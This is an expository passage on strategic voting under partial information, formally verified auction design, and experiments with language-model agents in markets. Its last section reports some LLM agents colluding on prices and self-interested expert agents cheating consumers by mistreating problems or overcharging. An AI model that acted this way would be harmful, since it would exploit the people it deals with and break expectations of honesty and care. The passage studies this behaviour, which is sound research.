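Philosophers call the first kind of knowledge *de dicto* and the second *de re*. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Borda rule, under which each voter gives 3 points to her first choice among four candidates, 2 to her second, 1 to her third and none to her last. The voter ranks the candidates c, b, a, d. She is unsure how one of the two other voters ranks them, so she considers two profiles possible. Ties go to b, then c, then d, then a. The table gives the total points for a, b, c and d in that order.

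| Ranking she submits | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| c, b, a, d (sincere) | 3, 5, 5, 5: b wins | 5, 5, 5, 3: b wins |
| c, a, b, d | 4, 4, 5, 5: c wins | 6, 4, 5, 3: a wins |
| c, d, b, a | 2, 4, 5, 7: d wins | 4, 4, 5, 5: c wins |

In either profile she could get her favourite, c, elected, so she knows that she can manipulate the election. But she can't use this knowledge, because every ranking that elects c in one profile gives her a worse result than sincere voting in the other.

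In a third case, a voter doesn't know exactly how the others will vote but can still manipulate without risk. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, call the set of profiles that a voter cannot rule out her information set. A false vote is a dominating manipulation if it is never worse for her than the sincere vote in any of these profiles and is better in at least one. Suppose our plurality voter knows that the other four have split either two for b and two for c, or one for b and three for c. Voting for b elects b in the first case and changes nothing in the second, so it is a dominating manipulation.

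Bakhtiari, van Ditmarsch and Saffidine (2018) work out how these notions are related in *How does uncertainty about other voters determine a strategic vote?* A voter who knows which manipulation works always has a dominating manipulation. But a voter can have a dominating manipulation without knowing which manipulation works. Our voter's dominating manipulation, for example, achieves nothing if three of the others have voted for c. Knowing only that some manipulation works does not guarantee a dominating one, as the Borda example shows.

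### What a voter can do with no information

If a voter knows only her own preferences, she cannot be sure that a manipulation will work under plurality. Bakhtiari and colleagues prove this for elections with enough voters. Their proof is that, for all she knows, everyone else shares her ranking. Her favourite would then win if she voted sincerely, so a false vote could not improve the result.

Conitzer and colleagues prove the stronger result that such a voter has no dominating manipulation under many common rules. These include Borda and every rule that elects a candidate who would beat each of the others head to head (a Condorcet winner) whenever one exists. The same holds for plurality and other rules that award points by rank if there are at least 6(m − 2) other voters, where m is the number of candidates (six other voters for three candidates).

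According to Conitzer and colleagues, under most rules a voter can even learn who is ahead without gaining a dominating manipulation. In our plurality election, c is ahead in both cases before our voter casts his ballot, so learning this does not help him. With the exact tallies, he would know which case he is in. A chair who wants sincere votes could therefore announce the leader but keep the tallies secret.

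Secrecy is less of an obstacle to manipulation by a group. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) studies coalitions that know nothing about how outsiders will vote, but know which results each combination of their own ballots could produce. It derives impossibility results for rules that depend only on first choices and for rules that always elect a candidate whom a majority ranks first. Plurality is a rule of both kinds, and a coalition in our five-voter election shows why it is vulnerable. Suppose two members rank the candidates a, b, c and a third ranks them b, a, c. If they vote sincerely and both outsiders vote for c, c wins on the tie-break. If all three vote for a, a wins however the outsiders vote. The coalition can therefore rule out the candidate all its members rank last without knowing anything about the outsiders' votes, though the third member gives up her chance of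 electing b.

### Manipulation that is hard to compute

A voter who has enough information may still have trouble working out how to use it. Conitzer and colleagues study a voter who knows most of every other voter's ranking of the candidates but is missing a few comparisons, such as whether somebody prefers b to d. The table shows how hard it is to determine whether this voter has a dominating manipulation.

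| Rule | Who wins | She knows every vote | A few comparisons are missing from each vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | Easy | Easy |
| Veto | Fewest last places | Easy | Easy |
| Borda | Most points | Easy | NP-hard |
| Copeland | Most head-to-head wins | Easy | NP-hard |
| Maximin | Best result in their worst head-to-head contest | Easy | NP-hard |
| Single transferable vote | Last one left after repeatedly removing the candidate with the fewest first places | NP-hard | NP-hard |

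"Easy" here means solvable in polynomial time. For Borda and maximin, four missing comparisons per vote are enough to make the problem NP-hard. Conitzer and colleagues find this encouraging because it suggests that hiding a little information could deter strategic voting.

The hardness results offer a small committee little protection against manipulation. The proof for Borda requires the number of candidates to grow. With three candidates there are only six rankings, and 20 other voters can split among them in 53,130 ways, which a computer can check quickly. Even in large elections, NP-hardness means only that some instances are difficult. Conitzer and colleagues call complexity a weak barrier when the manipulator has full information, since manipulations are often easy to find in practice.

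*Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) reports that the effect of missing information on the complexity of manipulation depends crucially on which of three aims the manipulating group has. Dey, Misra and Narahari (2016) distinguish these aims in *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting*, for a group that wants a particular candidate to win. A weak manipulation works for at least one way of filling in the missing comparisons, and a strong one works for all of them. An "opportunistic" manipulation works in every case where any choice of votes by the group would have worked.

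The word "opportunistic" here does not refer to harming anyone through private knowledge, nor does it imply that the vote is wise. If our plurality voter wanted to elect b, voting for b would be an opportunistic manipulation, because in the second case b cannot win whatever he does. That vote would also prevent a, whom he prefers, from winning.

### What polls change

The manager protected buyers in the cup market by telling them more, but telling voters more can give a manipulator the information he needs. Chopra and his co-authors suggest that opinion polls effectively serve as the first n − 1 stages of an n-stage election, since voters can adjust their choices after each poll.

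If a poll is accurate and nobody else reacts to it, its effect on a voter depends on what he knew before. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove that a voter who knows which manipulation works still knows this after any truthful announcement, because the announcement only removes possibilities. But an announcement can eliminate a dominating manipulation. For example, once our voter learns that three of the other four support c, voting for b can no longer help him.

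Even a voter who knows everyone's preferences has to predict how the others will vote, since they have usually seen the same polls and may vote strategically too. Suppose a poll of nine voters gives three votes each to a, b and c, ties go to c, and the supporters of a and b all rank c last. If one supporter of a switches to b, then b wins by four votes to three. If one supporter of b switches to a, then a wins. But if one supporter of a and one supporter of b both switch, the tally is unchanged and c wins. All six can see from the poll that switching would work if the others voted sincerely.

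Ignorance of other voters' preferences can itself cause insincere voting. In an example from Bakhtiari and colleagues, two children, Leela and Sunil, vote on which film to watch. Ties go to *Brave*, then *Alice in Wonderland*, then *Cars*. Both children rank *Cars* first, *Brave* second and *Alice* last, but Sunil thinks that Leela may have the opposite ranking. If he votes for *Cars* and she votes for *Alice*, they watch *Alice*, which he likes least. If he votes for *Brave*, it wins whatever she does. A cautious Sunil, who judges each vote by its worst result, therefore votes for *Brave*, and it wins even though both children prefer *Cars*.

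If Leela tells Sunil what she prefers, both can safely vote for *Cars*. Sunil's cautious vote for *Brave* is consistent with the immunity results of Conitzer and colleagues, since it is worse than a sincere vote when Leela votes for *Cars*. It protects him against *Alice* only because he controls half the votes. If there were two other voters, both might choose *Alice* and outvote him.

Bakhtiari and colleagues also use the children to show that preferences alone do not determine the result. When Sunil is unsure of Leela's ranking, both children voting for *Cars* cannot be an equilibrium. With the same preferences, it can be one if Sunil knows her ranking but she is not sure that he does.

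Whether polls do good or harm therefore depends on the case. In *Voter Response to Iterated Poll Information*, Reijngoud and Endriss (2012) varied the amount of information in a single poll to see when a voter gains or loses an incentive to manipulate, and then studied sequences of polls. They found that polls can improve election outcomes in some circumstances but may not in others.

### Neural networks that learn to manipulate

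The logical results concern what a voter can be sure of. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) study how much she can gain on average. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks, of 26 sizes, to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates, under eight voting rules.

Each network received one voter's utilities for the candidates and one of six kinds of information about the election, such as how many voters ranked each candidate first or who would win if everybody voted sincerely. It then chose one ranking of the candidates to submit, out of 720 possible rankings when there were six candidates. For training, the researchers generated random elections, computed which rankings would have been best for the voter, and rewarded the network for choosing one of those. They measured how much utility the network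 gained over sincere voting, as a share of the difference in utility between the voter's favourite and least favourite candidates. For comparison, they calculated the gains of an ideal manipulator who knew every vote.

They generated the elections in three ways. In the first, utilities were random and independent. In the second, the voters' rankings were scattered around a common one. In the third, voters and candidates were points on a plane, and voters preferred the candidates nearest to them.

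| Rule | What the networks achieved |
|---|---|
| Borda | High gains, which even small networks learned to make |
| Plurality | Gains from knowing only the order of the candidates by first places |
| Black's (the Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise the Borda winner) | Vulnerable, apparently because it falls back on Borda |
| Instant Runoff (a form of the single transferable vote) | Small gains, although an ideal manipulator gains more than under some other rules |
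| Nanson (repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores) | Gains with the first two kinds of election, none with the third |
| Stable Voting (a refinement of Split Cycle) | Almost no gains with 11 voters and six candidates, more with 10 voters |
| Minimax (the same rule as maximin) and Split Cycle (ignores the weakest majority in each cycle of majorities) | The most resistant overall, with no gains in the third kind of election |

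The most useful information was often simple. With the first two kinds of election, large enough networks could profit under all eight rules from knowing only which candidate in each pair a majority preferred. Knowing the sizes of the majorities added little, except under Borda and Black's. Knowing how many first places each candidate received, which newspapers usually report, was much less useful. With six candidates, networks given this information could profitably manipulate only plurality, and perhaps marginally Borda.

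Under Instant Runoff, a network given only the winner under sincere voting could achieve 30 to 40 per cent of the ideal manipulator's gains. Under Minimax and Split Cycle, the same information gave the networks almost no gain or even a loss. The Instant Runoff result is consistent with the finding of Conitzer and colleagues that knowing the leader seldom gives a voter a dominating manipulation. A network that maximises its average gain can use a manipulation that sometimes makes the result worse, if it improves the result more often, as our plurality voter would if he thought the first case likely enough. The absence of dominating manipulations therefore protects an election only from voters who won't risk a worse result.

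The experiments also confirm that NP-hardness is a weak defence against manipulation in small elections. Manipulating Nanson is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow, but the networks learned to manipulate it in elections with at most six candidates. Holliday and colleagues could not test more candidates with their method because the number of possible rankings grows too fast. They also trained only one manipulator at a time, with everyone else voting sincerely, so the results do not show which rules would resist manipulation if all voters used such networks.

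### Whether manipulation is opportunism

Voters who manipulate an election act intentionally and gain from what they know, so manipulation resembles opportunism. Under Luo's definition, however, an action must also change something another agent values from true to false. Nobody has won before the election, so when our voter gets b elected, he prevents a victory for the supporters of c rather than taking one away. Similarly, the collector who kept quiet about a rare cup prevented the stallholder from earning more.

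We can adapt the definition by comparing the result with what would have happened if the manipulator had voted sincerely. Manipulation then harms somebody under any rule that never elects a candidate when everybody prefers the same other candidate. Suppose a false vote changes the winner from x to y. If all the voters preferred y to x, the rule would not have elected x in the first place. At least one voter therefore prefers x to y and is worse off.

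If our voter has seen only the tallies of a secret ballot, he knows that two people support c, but not which two. He therefore knows that his vote harms someone, but not whom. Luo's definition requires an opportunist to know that he is harming a specific agent, so this vote is not opportunistic towards anyone. If the vote were taken by a show of hands, he could identify c's supporters, and the same vote could be opportunistic.

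Opportunism would still need a knowledge asymmetry, which manipulation does not. In a small committee, everybody may know everybody else's preferences, so the supporters of c can see what the strategic voter will do and why. They lose because they are outnumbered, and more information would not help them. Three of the five voters prefer b to c, so many people would think his insincere vote improved the result.

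A designer who nevertheless wanted to punish insincere votes would have trouble detecting them, because only the voter knows whether a vote for b is sincere. Fines are therefore of little use here, which leaves the designer to choose the voting rule and what to tell the voters.

The person running an election may fit the definition of opportunism better than the voters do. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) considers a planner who can influence the result by choosing the order in which she presents the candidates. If she knows the voters' preferences, she can often find an order that changes the winner to her advantage. The voters may not know that the order serves her interests, and a secret ballot does not protect them if she learned their preferences before they voted.

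## Checking auctions and other mechanisms with strategic logics

Some auctions can stop people from gaining by misreporting what they want, which hardly any voting rule can do. Suppose the market's manager holds a second-price auction for a sound cup, which Ada values at 10 and Ben at 7. They hand in sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays the loser's bid. Ada wins ties. The table shows what each bidder gains from various bids if the other bids truthfully.

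| Bidder | Bid | Result | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 6 | Loses | 0 |
| Ada | 8 | Wins and pays 7 | 3 |
| Ada | 10 (truthful) | Wins and pays 7 | 3 |
| Ada | 12 | Wins and pays 7 | 3 |
| Ben | 5 | Loses | 0 |
| Ben | 7 (truthful) | Loses | 0 |
| Ben | 9 | Loses | 0 |
| Ben | 12 | Wins and pays 10 | −3 |

Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, meaning that no other strategy gives a bidder a better result, whatever the other bidder does. If the highest rival bid is r, a bidder who values the cup at v gains v − r by winning. Her own bid affects only whether she wins. She wants to win when r is below v, and bidding v ensures that she does.

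In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid. If Ben bids 7, Ada gains nothing by bidding 10, but a bid of 7 would win the tie and gain her 3. If Ben bids 3, her best bid is 3. Knowing Ben's bid would therefore help Ada in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one. If Ben knew Ada's bid in the second-price auction, he could hurt her by bidding 9 so that she pays 9, but he would gain nothing from it.

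The proof for one cup takes a few lines. Proofs for auctions with many goods or several rounds are longer, and bidders may not follow them. *Computer-aided verification in mechanism design* (2015) warns that people who are not convinced that honesty is in their interest may strategise in unpredictable ways, which can limit designers to very simple mechanisms. It proposes constructing formal proofs that a computer can check.

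### From coalitions to strategies

The idea of treating a mechanism as a program and proving it correct is older. In a 2002 talk announced by the ILLC, Amsterdam's institute for logic, Marc Pauly presented a programming language for voting procedures, auctions and negotiations, with rules for proving that a procedure does what its designer wants. In 2003, he and Michael Wooldridge published a manifesto for using logic in mechanism design.

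They proposed alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), in which the formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ means that the members of coalition C have strategies that ensure φ whatever everybody else does. If bids in the second-price auction are whole numbers from 0 to 12, then:

- ⟨⟨Ada⟩⟩F(Ada wins) is true, because she can bid 12. F means "eventually".
- ⟨⟨Ben⟩⟩F(Ben wins) is false, because Ada might bid 12.
- ⟨⟨Ada, Ben⟩⟩F(the price is 0) is true, because Ben can bid 0.

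The manager learns from the last formula that the bidders can collude against her, but not whether Ben would agree to, because ATL doesn't represent preferences. *Logic for Automated Mechanism Design* (Wooldridge and colleagues, 2007) surveys extensions that add preferences and incomplete information.

ATL also cannot express a Nash equilibrium. To say that Ada has no better reply to Ben, a formula must compare two of her strategies while Ben's stays the same. ATL has no names for strategies, so it cannot refer to Ben's strategy a second time. Strategy Logic treats strategies as objects that formulas can name. The version in *Reasoning About Strategies* (2011), by Mogavero, Murano, Perelli and Vardi, separates choosing a strategy from assigning it to an agent. Here ∃s means "there is a strategy s", and (Ada, s) means "Ada plays s". The strategies s and u form a Nash equilibrium if Ada does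 at least as well under (Ada, s)(Ben, u) as under (Ada, t)(Ben, u) for every t, and the same is true for Ben.

An equilibrium of the second-price auction can still be a bad result, with the cup going to the person who values it less. If Ben bids 12 and Ada bids 0, he gets the cup for nothing and gains 7. Ada could win only by matching his bid and paying 12, so neither can do better by changing only their own bid. Truthful bidding is safe for both, but the rules do not require it.

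### The auction in formulas

The remaining obstacle was representing money, since the formulas of ordinary Strategy Logic are only true or false. *Strategic Reasoning in Automated Mechanism Design* (Maubert, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which every formula has a value between −1 and 1, and adds a knowledge operator. Mittelmann's doctoral thesis at Toulouse, *Logiques pour la Représentation et la Conception d'Enchères* (2022), gives the details.

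To fit the scale, we can divide the sums of money in the example by 100, so that Ada values the cup at 0.10. The main properties are then, in slightly simplified notation:

```
util_i     =  value_i(allocation) − pay_i

truthful:     for every bidder i and all strategies t,
              (i, t_i)(others, t) F(end ∧ util_i)  ≤  (i, honest_i)(others, t) F(end ∧ util_i)

rational:     0 ≤ util_i   for every bidder i

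efficient:    Σ value_i(allocation)  =  the highest total that any allocation could give
```

The expression F(end ∧ util_i) gives a bidder's final gain. The sign ∧ takes the smaller of two values, and "end" is −1 until the auction is over and 1 afterwards. F then takes the highest value over time, which is 0.03 for Ada. A comparison such as ≤ is 1 if true and −1 if false.

Individual rationality means that nobody loses by taking part. With truthful bids, Ada gains 0.03 and Ben gains 0, so the second-price auction is individually rational. It is also efficient, because the cup goes to the person who values it most. A first-price auction with truthful bids is individually rational and efficient too, since Ada wins and gains 0, but it fails the test of truthfulness because she could have gained by bidding 7.

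A model checker is a program that evaluates such formulas on a model. To confirm by brute force that honesty is best for Ada in the second-price auction, it can go through her 13 possible values, the 12 dishonest bids for each, and Ben's 13 possible bids, which makes 2,028 comparisons. With ten bidders, there are about 1.65 trillion. The general proof avoids these comparisons because only the highest rival bid matters.

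Maubert and colleagues show that model checking for their logic is PSPACE-complete, so it needs only polynomial memory but may take exponential time. The result assumes that agents choose their actions without remembering earlier rounds and that the set of possible values is finite. A successful check of values from 0 to 12 therefore proves nothing about a bidder who values the cup at 13. Proof assistants, which check each step of a written proof, do not have this limit. Researchers have used one of them, Coq, to verify the truthfulness of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which each winner pays the amount that the others lose because she takes part. With a single cup, this is the second-price auction. Ada pays 7 because without her Ben would have won the cup, which is worth 7 to him.

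### Bidders who do not know each other's values

When agents can see everything, a checker can often work backwards from the end of a game and find the best action in each state separately. This fails when an agent cannot tell two states apart, because she has to take the same action in both, and the best action in one may be bad in the other. The checker then has to compare whole strategies.

If agents also remember what has happened, their histories keep growing and the number of strategies has no limit. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) notes that imperfect information makes checking Strategy Logic undecidable, though some restricted versions remain manageable. Without memory, the number of strategies is finite. For example, in a Dutch auction, where the price falls until somebody accepts it, a bidder who can accept or wait at each of 13 prices has 2¹³ = 8,192 strategies.

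Mittelmann considers memoryless strategies sufficient for one-shot and English auctions, but not for a series of auctions in which bidders learn from one another. Allowing only memoryless strategies would exclude a bidder who remembers, for example, that Ben dropped out at 7 yesterday.

The 2021 approach also accounts for private information only partly. It requires a bidder's strategy to prescribe the same action in states she cannot tell apart, but to test whether a mechanism leads to the desired outcomes, it looks for an equilibrium separately for each combination of values. Suppose Ben values the cup at either 3 or 7 in a first-price auction, and Ada does not know which. The test may use an equilibrium in which she bids 3 in the first case and another in which she bids 7 in the second. Like the voter who knew that some manipulation would work but not which one, Ada has a good bid in each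 case but does not know which bid to make. The test of truthfulness is unaffected, because an honest bid depends only on the bidder's own value.

To find Ada's best bid, we need probabilities. Suppose Ben is equally likely to bid 3 or 7. If Ada bids 7, she always wins and gains 3. If she bids 3, she wins half the time and gains 7 when she wins, so her average gain is 3.5. She therefore bids 3, and Ben gets the cup half the time.

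*Formal Verification of Bayesian Mechanisms* (Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, 2023) covers such cases with Probabilistic Strategy Logic. Each bidder has one strategy for each value she might have, regardless of the others' values. The paper distinguishes three points at which to judge a mechanism: before anybody knows their own value (*ex ante*), when each knows only their own (*interim*), and when all values are known (*ex post*). In a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium, no bidder who knows her own value can raise her expected gain by switching strategy.

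The probabilistic logic can also describe mechanisms that use chance. In a "buy-it-now or take-a-chance" auction, a bidder can buy at a fixed price. If nobody does, the item goes at random to one of the h highest bidders, who pays the highest bid outside that group. If h is 2, the third-highest bidder values the item at 4, and everyone bids truthfully, Ada has an even chance of paying 4 for an item worth 10 to her, an expected gain of 3. If she knows the others' values, she should therefore buy at any fixed price below 7.

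The paper again considers memoryless strategies, and its upper bound on the space needed to check these formulas is triply exponential in the size of the formula (3-EXPSPACE) and singly exponential in the size of the system. The problem is undecidable for strategies with full memory.

One of the paper's examples is wrong, and running the check would have revealed the error. Mittelmann and colleagues state that the Dutch auction has a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium in which the bidder with the highest value wins and pays her full value. Suppose that Ada and Ben each value the cup at 7 or 10 with equal probability, independently of each other, and that the price falls by 1 at a time. The claimed result requires a bidder who values the cup at 10 to accept at 10, and one who values it at 7 to wait at least until the price reaches 7. But if Ada's value is 10, she gains nothing by accepting at 10, whereas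 by waiting until 8 she would gain 2 whenever Ben's value is 7, or 1 on average, so this is not an equilibrium. The winner of a Dutch auction pays what she bids, which is usually less than her value.

Mittelmann's thesis makes the same claim for ordinary Nash equilibrium, where it holds only because the test is weak. The test requires just one equilibrium with the desired outcome, whether or not anyone would play it. Suppose Ada values the cup at 10 and Ben values it at 7, and both plan to accept at 10. Ada wins the tie and gains nothing, but she cannot do better by waiting, because Ben would then take the cup at 10. Ben's plan is foolish, since he would lose 3 if he got the cup, but he loses nothing as long as Ada accepts.

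### Letting the computer write the rules

A designer can also state the properties she wants and have a computer look for a mechanism that satisfies them, instead of checking a finished one. *Automated Synthesis of Mechanisms* (Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this with quantitative Strategy Logic. The algorithm lists the scores that a specification could receive and, starting from the highest, looks for a mechanism that reaches each score. It returns the first one it finds.

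One example is based on the Japanese auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains. The specification defines how the price moves, when the auction ends and what the winner pays. It also requires every combination of values to have a Nash equilibrium that is efficient and leaves nobody worse off. The researchers prove that a mechanism with these properties exists and that the algorithm finds one.

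Because formulas can be satisfied to different degrees, the designer can also ask for the best available compromise when results such as the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rule out a perfect mechanism. For example, she can ask for the highest possible total value instead of requiring full efficiency.

In general, no algorithm can solve the synthesis problem. It is solvable if the basic quantities can take only finitely many values and either the number of actions is fixed in advance or the agents take turns. Even then, the time bound for both auction examples is triply exponential. For an argument of 3, a triple exponential is already 2²⁵⁶, a 78-digit number. Mittelmann and colleagues argue that the time depends only on the size of the specification, which is usually small, but their own specification repeats the requirement of a good equilibrium for every combination of the bidders' values.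 They assume that no two bidders have the same value, so with 13 possible values there are 156 combinations for two bidders and about a billion for ten.

The synthesis method also makes two assumptions that matter for opportunism, namely that agents remember everything and that they see everything that happens. Agents need memory because the problem is undecidable for memoryless strategies, even under the two restrictions. They see everything because each agent can tell all the model's states apart. A designer who wants rules that work between an informed seller and an ignorant buyer therefore cannot yet specify the buyer's ignorance in this version of the logic.

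### Advertising, networks and software bidders

Search engines sell advertising space through repeated auctions, often using a generalised second-price rule. For every click, each advertiser pays the next bid below their own. Unlike the ordinary second-price auction for a single item, this rule is not truthful. Suppose the top position brings 10 clicks a day and the second brings 9. Ada values a click at 10, Ben at 7 and a third advertiser at 1.

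| Ada's bid | Position | Price per click | Ada's daily gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (truthful) | Top | 7 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| 6 | Second | 1 | 9 × 9 = 81 |

*Reasoning about Human-Friendly Strategies in Repeated Keyword Auctions* (2022) analyses these auctions with a version of quantitative Strategy Logic. It limits bidders to "natural" strategies, which are short lists of rules such as "if I lost the last auction, raise my bid by 1". These model people and simple programs more realistically than a table with an entry for every possible history. They also allow some memory while keeping the set of strategies finite.

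*Formal Verification of Diffusion Auctions* (2025) considers sellers who reward participants for telling their contacts about an auction. Without a reward, a participant may prefer to stay silent. For example, if the seller has reached only Ben, and Ben knows that Ada would want the cup, he can avoid competition by not telling her. The paper's logic describes how news of an auction spreads and what strategies several sellers have. For any one finite mechanism, we can replace a statement about strategies with a longer one that lists every strategy, but no single replacement works for every mechanism.

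Bidders may not follow a strategy even when it is proven to be the best one. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), agents built on language models bid in a sealed-bid VCG auction, where the best strategy is to bid truthfully, and whether they did so depended on the language model.

### Opportunism in a verified auction

Suppose the cup in the second-price auction has a hidden crack that makes it worthless to Ada. She and Ben think it is sound and bid 10 and 7. The auction still passes every test, because the formulas use a fixed value of the cup for each bidder, which is 10 for Ada. They therefore give her a gain of 3, although she has paid 7 for a worthless cup. To show the loss, the model must include the crack as a feature of the state and make her final gain depend on it.

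The check also covers only the agents and actions in the model. A seller who opens the envelopes and sees bids of 10 and 7 can add a false bid of 9, so Ada pays 9 instead of 7. If bidders expect this, bidding honestly is no longer their best strategy, because a high bid now raises the price. But if the seller has no actions in the model, the auction will still pass the check for truthfulness.

The logic of Maubert and colleagues could express what is wrong with the false bid, because it can describe knowledge. Mittelmann's thesis uses the knowledge operator mainly to set targets for the seller's revenue. For example, suppose Ben knows that Ada values the cup at either 8 or 10. He is sure that somebody values it at 8 or more, while Ada is sure that somebody values it at 10. The target is the second-highest of these figures, 8, which is more than the 7 that a second-price auction would raise.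 Silvio Micali and Jing Chen designed a mechanism that guarantees almost this much by rewarding bidders for what they know about one another. Bidders' knowledge is a source of income for the seller here, and the formulas do not cover whether anyone loses money through ignorance.

To look for opportunism, we can combine these formulas with Luo's definition. Let φ(s) mean that strategy s leaves the seller better off and the buyer worse off than honest selling would. The rules leave no room for this kind of exploitation if the following formula is true from every starting position:

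```
∀s. ¬( K_seller φ(s)  ∧  ¬K_buyer φ(s)  ∧  K_seller ¬K_buyer φ(s) )
```

The false bid violates the formula if the seller has seen the envelopes and Ada thinks that Ben may have bid 9 himself, in which case the false bid would cost her nothing. Since the formula belongs to the same logic, checking it still takes only polynomial space for memoryless agents. It compares the outcome with honest selling rather than the situation before the sale, so it would also cover the collector who bought a rare cup for 5, if we exchange the roles of buyer and seller. However, it has the same gap as Luo's definition. If Ada knows that Ben never bids more than 7, she knows what a false bid of 9 would cost her, so the bid does not count as opportunism under the formula even if she has no idea that the seller has made one.

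## Language-model agents that bargain with private information

The formal work predicts that a seller who knows more than a buyer, and who cares most about money, may use that knowledge against her, but it cannot show whether any real agent does so. Language-model agents are convenient for testing this because researchers can choose what to tell each agent and repeat the same deal many times. In experiments from 2026, such agents haggle over prices, sell services that customers cannot judge, and describe goods that others cannot inspect.

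### A supplier that knows what the purchaser can pay

In the bargaining study from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, a supplier and a purchaser negotiate the price of a product. Only the supplier knows its cost, c, and only the purchaser knows the most it is willing to pay, m. In each round the supplier names a price and the purchaser replies with its own. They have a deal as soon as the two prices match, and the negotiation fails if they don't match within ten rounds. The supplier wants a deal at the highest feasible price, and the purchaser wants one at the lowest.

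The researchers gave the supplier four different amounts of information about the purchaser and tested each with two pairs of values for c and m, which makes eight configurations. The gain to divide is always m − c = 80, and they measured how much of it goes to the supplier when the price is p:

```
I = (p − c) / (m − c)
```

| What the supplier knows besides its own cost | Block A: c = 40, m = 120 | Block B: c = 70, m = 150 |
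|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | Baseline | Baseline |
| A vague hint that the purchaser is in a hurry | Share slightly below the control | Share above the control |
| That the purchaser is in a hurry and has no other supplier | Share no higher than 0.56 | Almost no deals |
| All this and the purchaser's limit, m | Share of 0.56 | Share of 0.68 |

With full knowledge, the supplier sold at about 85 in block A and 124 in block B. Both prices are above the halfway points of 80 and 110, but well below the purchaser's limits.

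The supplier's earnings did not rise steadily as it gained knowledge. Deals in block B may have failed because the supplier knew the purchaser was desperate, but not what it could afford, and insisted on a price above 150. The paper's appendix describes a supplier that opens very high and concedes little, and a purchaser that bluffs about having other options. But the supplier had the same information in block A, where the paper reports no such collapse in deals.

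The paper's description of the experiment omits the number of runs per configuration, so it is hard to tell how much of this pattern is due to chance. Suppose the researchers ran each configuration three times and the third one in block B never ended in a deal. If half of all negotiations failed anyway, each configuration would have a one in eight chance of failing all three times, so about one of the eight configurations would be expected to do so. If only one negotiation in ten failed, the chance for each configuration would be one in a thousand. Block B is block A with 30 added to both the cost and the limit, so a supplier that cared only about profit would have the same reason to bargain hard in each. The hint nevertheless had opposite effects in the two blocks, which may be due to chance or to the way the agents handle particular numbers.

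The study may also have varied more than the supplier's knowledge. The appendix describes a purchaser with a tight deadline in the second configuration of each block and a purchaser with no other suppliers in the third. If the purchaser in the control faces neither constraint, its greater need for the product in the other configurations may explain some of the difference. The researchers could separate the two effects by giving the purchaser the same deadline in every configuration and changing only what the supplier knows.

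The measure leaves out failed negotiations as well as deals exactly at the purchaser's limit. Suppose an uninformed supplier always made a deal and earned 40, half of the gain. An informed supplier that gets 0.68 of the gain earns about 54 per deal, but if more than 26 per cent of its negotiations failed, it would earn less on average than the uninformed supplier, even if it exploited its information in every deal it made.

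The paper's experiment on price-fixing had only five runs in each group. Three sellers with a cost of 10 set prices over ten rounds and could message one another. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose steadily or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the sellers also received advice to value long-term returns, and in three of five when they also had a patient, reward-seeking persona. If we randomly reassigned the ten runs in the last two groups, all three collusive runs would land in the persona group one time in twelve.

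### Services that customers cannot judge

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) studied credence goods, services whose buyers may not know what they needed even after paying. For example, a car owner can tell whether her car runs, but not whether a cheaper repair would have been enough. All the agents in the study used GPT-5.1.

In each market, four experts compete for four consumers. Each consumer is equally likely to have a serious or a minor problem and does not know which, but experts always diagnose it correctly. The expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and cures either problem, while the cheap one costs 2 and cures only the minor problem. A cure is worth 10 to the consumer, and a consumer who stays out of the market earns 1.6. Consumers see every expert's prices before choosing an expert. Experts can cheat by giving too little treatment,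 giving too much, or charging for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one.

Erlei and Meub compared three sets of rules. The table shows the predicted outcomes if everyone is selfish and reasons perfectly. An expert would then earn an average of 1 per consumer under all three.

| Rule | Predicted prices | Consumer's average gain | Total gain in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 for everybody, always with the cheap treatment | 2 | 12 |
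| Verifiability: experts must charge for the treatment they give | 3 for the cheap treatment, 7 for the expensive one | 5 | 24 |
| Liability: experts must cure the problem | 5 for everybody | 5 | 24 |

Verifiability works only if consumers think about the experts' profits. An expert who charges 3 and 7 earns 1 from either treatment and has no reason to cheat. An expert who charges 3 and 6 looks cheaper, but earns 1 from the cheap treatment and nothing from the expensive one, so a selfish expert will always give the cheap one at those prices. A consumer who understands this expects to gain 10/2 − 3 = 2 from the second expert and 5 from the first.

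The researchers also varied the experts' aims. Some had no stated objective, while others were told to pursue their own interest, to avoid inequality, or to maximise everyone's total gain. For each combination of rule and aim, they ran 50 single-round markets. They also ran 16-round markets, 15 for each combination, which left out liability but varied whether consumers could recognise an expert they had visited before.

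Most consumers stayed out of the single-round markets unless the experts were liable or were told to maximise the total gain. Experts told to maximise the total gain attracted customers with ruinously low prices. Self-interested experts and those with no stated objective tried to cheat whenever they could, while the other two kinds hardly ever did. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most consumers entered the market, but the experts that had cheated before kept cheating. Verifiability did no better than having no rule.

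The experts therefore behaved much as the theory predicts, but the consumers did not. According to Erlei and Meub, consumer agents looked at how high the prices were and ignored what the difference between the prices implied about the expert's incentives. Such a consumer would choose the expert who charges 3 and 6.

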